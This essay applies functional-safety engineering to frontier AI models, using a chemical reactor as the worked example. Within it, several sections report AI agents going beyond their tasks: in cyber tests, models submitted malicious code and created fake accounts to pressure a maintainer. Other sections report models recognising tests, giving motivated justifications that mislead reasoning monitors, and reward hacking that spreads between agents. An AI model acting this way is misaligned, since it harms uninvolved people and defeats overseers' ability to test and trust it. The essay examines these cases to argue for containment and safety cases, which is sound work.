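The most serious dispute about a frontier model in a critical domain comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The US military used Maven, Palantir software that helps staff find and select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

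Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

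These accounts may all be true. Software can work as designed and still present a school as a military target if its records are old. A person who approves the target will catch the error only with newer information, or with enough time to look for it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Several teams can work at once, so each review could have taken longer, but the rate suggests how little checking a formal approval step may involve. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can tell whether Claude's output contributed to the deaths.

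### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has the best-known measure of how reliably they complete long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model runs. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

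Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Estimates for the longest tasks are imprecise. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but the example shows how much uncertainty a single figure can leave out.

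Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's tasks mostly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to 16 to 40 minutes. A model that watched a plant's control screens would be doing this kind of screen-based work.

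Models are weaker still where nobody can check the answer automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many control room decisions need similar judgement, and operators may not learn for months whether they decided correctly.

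### From half the time to 998 times in 1,000

A 50% success rate is useful when someone can check the result and try again. A safety function usually gets one attempt, and the person detector's function has to succeed on 99.8% of demands. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. The model assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, halving with each additional time horizon. For a required success rate q,

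T(q) = T(50%) × ln(1/q) ÷ ln 2

With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this gives about 23 minutes at 99% and under 5 minutes at 99.8%.

There is some evidence that even these figures are too generous. In a 2025 post in *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdo lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%. METR itself fits a different curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. If the newest models had the same slope as GPT-5, the two methods would give:

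| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's type of curve, with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.8% | 4.7 minutes | 48 seconds |

The two methods' estimates differ sixfold in the last row because both extrapolate far beyond the data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier set of 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Most of the estimates for 99% and 99.8% fall in that range, so a small change in the required success rate can move the horizon a long way. A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that even METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

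METR's tasks are also not safety demands. A person needs about a second to see whether someone is standing in the danger zone. For a one-second task, Ord's formula gives an error rate of about 7 in a million, nearly 300 times lower than the function's target, but results on software tasks don't justify believing that figure. The formula shows how quickly a long time horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. It cannot show whether a model is fit for a particular safety function.

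Direct measurements at 99% would be better, but METR does not report them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such measurements would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR normally runs each model six times per task. Even if all six runs succeed, the rule for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate on that task is below 39%.

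In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of failure therefore depends heavily on the task, as a systematic failure depends on its trigger. Running the model again would not help with the tasks it always fails. But on a narrow task that it always passes, the model might be much more reliable than its average success rate implies. A developer could test this by running it on 1,500 varied, realistic cases of that one task. The result would still hold only under the usual conditions, including that the tests match real use.

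### When a model goes outside its task

When the person detector fails, the machine keeps running although someone is in the zone. An agent with access to a computer can also do things that nobody asked for. The best-documented case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On 28 July 2026, its security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

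The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models a cybersecurity test in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see their full abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

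The circumstances were unusual because, Cyber Daily reports, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had also not realised that models needed explicit instructions against these methods even after alignment training, which is meant to make them respect such limits. But faulty set-ups and missing instructions also occur in industry, and a safety function has to work when other things have gone wrong.

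*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the causes in simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue and, separately, asked it about the planned attack. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run, even with 16 pieces added. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

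An assessor who only questioned the model would have got reassuring answers. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by writing that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers classified many of these arguments as clearly invalid, and every invalid one favoured continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion causes it, though they have only indirect evidence. Motivated reasoning also makes monitors that read a model's reasoning less effective, because the model can give an acceptable explanation for a bad action.

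The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
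| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, apparently more because of obstacles than restraint. A more capable successor might overcome those obstacles, so a good record for one model is weak evidence about the next, whereas a better person detector should miss fewer people. All these results come from cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues have no evidence on how far they apply to other work.

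### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models in the table behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

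Recognition can also distort results in the other direction. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it treated the targets as unreal, so its 32% could overstate what it would do in real use. Its actions still went beyond its instructions.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the testing fails one of IEC's conditions for statistical testing, that the tests must match real use. Developers who forget to test a person detector on people wearing rain capes can add those tests. A model that recognises tests is harder to correct for, because more tests of the same kind only add evidence about how it behaves when it recognises them.

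A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An industrial agent could make the same mistake if engineers used similar instructions for training exercises and live operation.

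Anthropic found three of these cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. In most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do the same, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. The missed case shows how hard it is to meet another of IEC's conditions, that testers detect every failure.

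### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run several agents together, so one agent's misconduct can affect the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the job.

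Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Two person detectors may miss the same people because they learned from similar images, but neither changes its behaviour after watching the other. Agents that can see one another's work may change their behaviour, which adds a second cause of joint failure to the errors that similar models already share. Vaid's percentages come from experiments on cheating and should not be applied directly to a control room. They are still a reason for a plant that used one agent to check another to hide each agent's work from the rest. The finding about rejected cheats also suggests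 that catching a cheating agent may not be enough once the others have seen what it did.

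## Whether the reasoning applies to frontier models

The case for restricting learned components rests on five objections: nobody can fully specify the components, nobody can inspect them, tests may not match real use, retraining can change anything, and similar components fail together. Engineers developed these objections for fixed functions such as the person detector, but a frontier model could have a much wider job.

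An agent might run a chemical reactor in which two liquids give off heat as they react. If the liquids flow in too fast or the cooling is too weak, the heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, and the vessel can burst. A conventional shutdown system measures the temperature and closes the feed valve at 120 °C. The agent sets the feed and cooling rates, plans production, reads maintenance reports and answers questions from the staff.

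### An open task with limited commands

The person detector's requirement fits into one sentence, even without a definition of "person". The instruction "run the reactor well" covers situations that nobody has listed, such as a contaminated delivery or a maintenance report that contradicts a sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see no way to do a hazard analysis for a general-purpose system as such. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against stated requirements, not a "generic" vehicle.

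Engineers can specify part of what a frontier model must do once it has a particular job. Plant engineers know the main hazards of their reactor, and the agent controls it by setting a few numbers. A rule such as "the feed never exceeds 40 litres a minute" applies in every situation and can be enforced with a few lines of code, whereas no such rule can catch the cases where a person detector misses someone.

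The agent loses this advantage if it also gets an ordinary computer account. It could then edit the alarm list, approve a work permit or order the wrong chemical, and no short list of numerical limits covers all of these actions. The lack of a specification is therefore a stronger objection to a frontier model with broad access than to the person detector, but it can be a weaker objection if the model can only change a few settings.

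### What a model's explanations are worth

Frontier models have far more parameters than a person detector, so inspecting them is even less practical. But an operator can ask the agent why it cut the feed. It might answer that one sensor reads four degrees above the other two and is probably faulty. This answer is useful because the operator can check it against the three readings.

A model's explanation of its action is another output of the model, not a record of the calculation behind the action. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. Bloomfield and Rushby also see limits to what self-explanation can add. An assessor can use an explanation as a list of facts to check, but not as a replacement for code review.

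Developers' early decisions affect how much of a model's reasoning an assessor can read. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give the example of a new design that performs better but hides more of that reasoning. They want managers to consider such risks before development starts.

### Tests that the model recognises

A person detector has no idea whether an entry is staged, but a frontier model may recognise a test. Suppose that the agent recognises 90% of its test scenarios and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. If its failure rate in real use is p, it fails only 0.1p of the tests. After 1,500 failure-free tests, the testers can say with 95% confidence that

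0.1p < 0.002, so p < 0.02

The tests support a claim ten times weaker than the one they seem to support. If nobody knows what share of the tests the model recognises, the tests support no claim about real use.

The plant could instead give the agent live data while an operator stays in control, and record what the agent would have done. Because the situations are real, the agent would see fewer signs that it is being tested. But if the reactor gets dangerously hot once in ten years, a year-long trial will probably include no such event. The agent's choices also would not affect the next reading, so the trial would not show how it copes with the results of its own mistakes.

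Open-ended work makes the problem worse. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about "fat tails", where each kind of unusual situation is very rare but there can be so many kinds that one or another occurs fairly often. General benchmarks do not help much because, as Khlaaf and Myers West argue, good results on puzzles or generic tasks are not evidence of how well a model will do a particular critical job.

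### New versions and changing notes

Frontier developers release new models every few months, while a reactor may run for decades. Each new version is a new component, and if the plant uses the model over the internet, the supplier may decide when that model changes. The plant's owner could insist on keeping one version, but its known weaknesses would then remain.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its parameters are fixed, because many agents write notes for later use and receive new instructions from staff. If an agent wrongly notes that a sensor is unreliable, it may ignore that sensor for months. The plant would have to review changes to notes and instructions the way it reviews changes to software. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) lists when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment as an open research question.

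### One fault in many plants

Suppose the same model runs 500 reactors, and each has an accident once in 5,000 years. Together they average one accident every ten years. If the causes are local, the accidents happen one at a time. If they all come from a fault in the model that a single update triggers everywhere, all 500 reactors could have an accident on the same day, once in 5,000 years. The average is the same in both cases, and a SIL calculation for a single plant does not distinguish between them.

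Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis, to distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular person dies, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. A fault shared across plants leaves individual risk unchanged but greatly increases the chance of a very large disaster. Conventional controllers of the same make can also share faults, but agents can also copy one another's misconduct. Owners could reduce the danger by installing updates in a few plants first.

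### Checks that the agent cannot skip

Unlike the person detector, the agent can check its work before raising the feed, for example by running a simulation of the reactor or asking someone to take another measurement. This should prevent some mistakes, but if the agent decides when to run the simulation and how to interpret it, the same misunderstanding can make both the decision and the check wrong. Mythos 5 also came up with invalid reasons to continue actions it should have stopped.

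The check is worth more if conventional software runs the simulation and rejects any change that fails, which is another form of containment. The agent's own checks can reduce how often the protective equipment has to act, but the integrity claim should rest on a check the agent cannot skip.

### "Safe AI" or "safe use of AI"

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object that assurance work tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is needed. They argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and that this is not feasible for AI. They would therefore put as little trust as possible in the model and surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional and highly assured. They are wary of relying on guardrails inside the model or on people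 reviewing its output.

Their approach suits the reactor because a thermometer can detect the main hazard. They acknowledge that it is harder to apply to a self-driving car, where a guard may itself need AI to perceive other vehicles.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Buhl and colleagues want frontier developers to write safety cases for self-regulation and for regulators. They think rudimentary ones are already feasible, but expect that safety cases for future systems will require major research advances, partly because harm from opaque models with open-ended uses is hard to predict. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), ranks sixteen arguments developers could use by how practical they are, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. One of the best-ranked arguments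 relies on the model's written reasoning, and the Mythos 5 results have since made that argument less attractive.

These safety cases are about the model and what it could help someone do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "upstream" safety and aims to connect it to "downstream" safety, which is safety in a particular use. Its whole-system case has one part on ethical trade-offs, one on the system and its hazards, and others on the models in the system. For the reactor, the system part would cover the shutdown valve and the operators, and the general-purpose model's part would cover its evaluations and guardrails. Each claim about the model would have to connect to a hazard of the reactor.

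Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier developers use the term "safety case" but have not adopted enough of the method. Developers mostly argue at release that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not only because test aircraft did not crash. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

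This criticism matters in practice for the reactor because the plant owner knows the hazards, the developer knows how the model was trained, and neither knows both. Under IEC 61508, the supplier of a certified component provides a safety manual, which states how the buyer may use the component and under what conditions the supplier's claims hold. The reactor's safety case would need something similar from the model's developer.

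Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory method. Industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible.

### Whether a general agent can have an integrity level

One argument against using safety integrity levels (SILs) for frontier models is that they fit known hazards, not general agents. An engineer calculates a SIL from a named hazard, a demand rate and a tolerable rate of harm, and a general-purpose model has none of these by itself.

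This is true of the model but not of the reactor. If the tolerable rate for the vessel bursting is once in 5,000 years, that limit applies no matter who or what controls the feed, so engineers can still use it to assign the shutdown function a safety integrity level (SIL).

The argument is stronger for hazards that the plant's analysis never considered. An agent with internet access might harm another company's systems, as Mythos 5 tried to do, and nobody can estimate a demand rate for that from the plant's records. Restricting the agent's access is more useful here than calculating a SIL.

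### The comparison with human operators

Some people consider it unfair to demand SIL 2 from an agent when the operators it would replace do not meet any SIL. Process engineers often assume that a trained operator fails to respond correctly to about one alarm in ten, which is at the least reliable end of the SIL 1 range.

But plants do not rely on operators alone. Designers of safety-critical systems have always expected people and components to fail, as Agrell writes in Digi.no, and they add barriers that stop one error from becoming an accident. The comparison therefore supports giving the agent the operator's job with the same barriers in place, but not the shutdown system's job, which operators do not do either.

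Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people, and that safety concerns the harm a system does while pursuing its purpose, not how well it achieves that purpose. The reactor's barriers illustrate the first point, because their designers had human mistakes in mind, such as opening the wrong valve. An agent could change twenty settings in a second, and the same mistake could occur in 500 plants within an hour.

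Even so, the human record is a useful minimum standard for the control job. If an agent caused fewer dangerous upsets than the operators did, and the shutdown system could handle the kinds it caused, the plant would become safer. The owner would need evidence of both, since an agent that caused fewer upsets could still cause a kind that nobody has built a barrier against.

### What developers' own limits measure

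Frontier developers have their own safety thresholds, which Khlaaf and Myers West consider weaker than established practice. In that practice, society decides how much risk to tolerate, engineers express that decision as a number, such as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and a safety case shows that the system meets it. In their frameworks, developers instead claim, for example, that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "catastrophe" or saying how unlikely one must be.

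The frameworks mostly set limits on capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical knowledge build and use a weapon of mass destruction.

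The latest proposals do not change this:

| Source | What the limit applies to | Failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures of a safety function | Yes, per demand or per hour |
| OpenAI's framework | Capabilities in three areas | No |
| OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | How far AI exceeds people | No |
| Anthropic's proposal of November 2026 | Speed of progress, with audits and outside evaluators | No |

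In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards before each increase in capability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as the shared measure a week earlier.

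Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

A plant owner could not use a perplexity limit to estimate how often an agent overheats the reactor. The limit could even favor the less safe model, since a model with lower perplexity is more worrying under the proposal but might make fewer mistakes with the feed.

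In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people), and control over the general pace of progress. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but a functional-safety engineer would ask him to quantify them.

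Developers have a good reason to limit capabilities. Their frameworks largely address deliberate misuse, and nobody knows how many people will try to build a weapon or how their methods will change. A capability threshold roughly measures how bad the harm could be. But developers could still set a maximum failure rate for the safeguard, such as letting through at most one in 1,000 harmful requests in a stated set of attacks. This would be a PFD for known attacks and would not cover methods that attackers invent later.

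Khlaaf and Myers West also ask for more than engineers can normally show for conventional software, whose failure rate the industry accepts largely by convention. Their argument is more convincing about setting targets than about proving that a model meets them.

Commentators also disagree about who should set the limits. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's view that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which are acceptable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but doubts that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

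### An agent running a chemical plant

How much these objections matter for the reactor depends on what the agent may do. Suppose that the vessel may burst at most once in 5,000 years, that under human control it reaches 120 °C once in ten years, and that the shutdown system has a PFD of 0.002. The plant then just meets its target. The table shows what could happen with an agent, using invented figures:

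| Arrangement | Reactor reaches 120 °C | Protection | Vessel bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators only | Once in 10 years | Shutdown system | Once in 5,000 years |
| Agent advises | Once in 5 years | Shutdown system | Once in 2,500 years |
| Agent acts within limits | Once a month | Same shutdown system | About once in 250 years |
| Agent replaces the shutdown system | Once in 10 years | Agent, which misses half | Once in 20 years |

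**Advising.** The agent receives exported data and recommends settings, which an operator enters. The second row is calculated for an agent that makes one dangerous recommendation a year and operators who reject 90% of these. The accepted ones add one demand on the shutdown system every ten years, which doubles the accident rate. Advice can therefore make a plant less safe even when the agent controls nothing. The agent might also prevent some existing demands by warning of problems early. The owner should compare the two effects in a trial, and check whether operators reject fewer bad recommendations as they get used to good ones.

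**Acting within limits.** The agent changes the settings itself, and the shutdown system stays in place. If the agent overheats the reactor every month, an accident follows soon after the shutdown system fails. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.002 corresponds to about 0.004 dangerous failures a year, or one in 250 years. To meet the target without trusting the agent to overheat the reactor less often, the owner needs a shutdown system with at most 0.0002 dangerous failures a year. That requires SIL 3 equipment, which process plants can buy.

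The agent must also be unable to change the shutdown system. This matters more for a frontier model than for an ordinary controller, because a faulty controller does not look for a way around its limits, while a frontier model may do so and may have the hacking skills to succeed. There should therefore be no network connection through which the model could change the shutdown settings.

Engineers also have to repeat the hazard analysis, assuming the agent might send any permitted commands in any order. A temperature limit on the reactor does not help if the agent pumps two incompatible chemicals into a storage tank. Each such hazard needs its own barrier, or the agent must have no control over the equipment involved.

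With these precautions, this arrangement looks defensible because the safety claim does not depend on what the model understands, how it behaves in tests or which version is running. A bad agent would cause many unnecessary shutdowns, but these would give the plant's owner a reason to remove it before anyone is hurt.

**Replacing the shutdown system.** All the original objections apply if the agent also has to recognise the danger and close the valve. It would need a PFD of 0.002, shown for the version in use with tests that it did not recognise. The agent may also have overheated the reactor because it misunderstood the reaction, and the same misunderstanding could stop it from closing the valve. If it fails to close the valve half the time, the vessel bursts once in 20 years. A second copy of the model would probably make the same mistake.

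The plant would also gain very little, because a thermometer and a relay already do this job, which requires no understanding of chemistry. A model could be useful for hazards that instruments detect poorly, such as a small leak visible on a camera. It could trigger a shutdown alongside the conventional system but would have no power to prevent one.

### Having a model write the safety software

A frontier model might contribute more to safety by writing conventional software than by running the plant. Engineers would state a requirement in formal logic, and the model would write a program and a proof that the program meets it. A small conventional program, the proof checker, would verify every step of the proof. The model would not be connected to the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby also point to uses in which something else can check an AI system's output.

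Suppose the reactor has three temperature sensors and the requirement is to close the valve whenever at least two of them read above 120 °C. The model writes a program that sorts the three readings and closes the valve if the middle one is above 120 °C. A short proof shows that the program meets the requirement. If at least two readings are above 120 °C, at most one is not, so the middle reading must be above 120 °C. The proof covers every possible set of readings, which no number of tests could do.

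If the model makes a mistake in the program, it cannot produce a valid proof, and the checker rejects the attempt. The engineers therefore do not have to trust the model, inspect its parameters or know whether it detected that it was being tested. The next version of the model can work quite differently without affecting installed programs. Models can already write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics.

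A proof still leaves several questions open:

- *Is the requirement right?* If two sensors get stuck at 90 °C, the program keeps the valve open, exactly as specified, while the reactor overheats.
- *What does the proof assume?* A model could make its task easier by assuming that the sensors never differ by more than five degrees. The proof would be valid, but not for a plant with a broken sensor.
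- *Does the installed system match the proof?* The program has to be translated for the controller and run fast enough, and the checker itself must be correct.
- *Does the equipment work?* A proof about software does not stop a valve from jamming.

The requirement is likely to be the weakest point. Take the earlier calculation for conventional software, which gave a PFD of 0.001. Suppose that a proof makes the assessor 99.99% sure that the program meets its requirement, but that the assessor is only 99% sure that the requirement is right. If a faulty program still fails on at most one demand in ten, the result is

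(0.0001 + 0.01) × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

The proof has hardly strengthened the claim. People who know the reactor have to read the requirement and the assumptions, and the model should not be the only author of either. This is still much less work than reviewing a whole program, and the engineers can use the time they save for the hazard analysis.

The method works for the shutdown system because engineers can specify what the system must do in terms of temperatures and valve positions. It cannot produce a person detector that is proven to work, or prove that an agent will run the reactor well, because nobody can write either requirement in formal logic.
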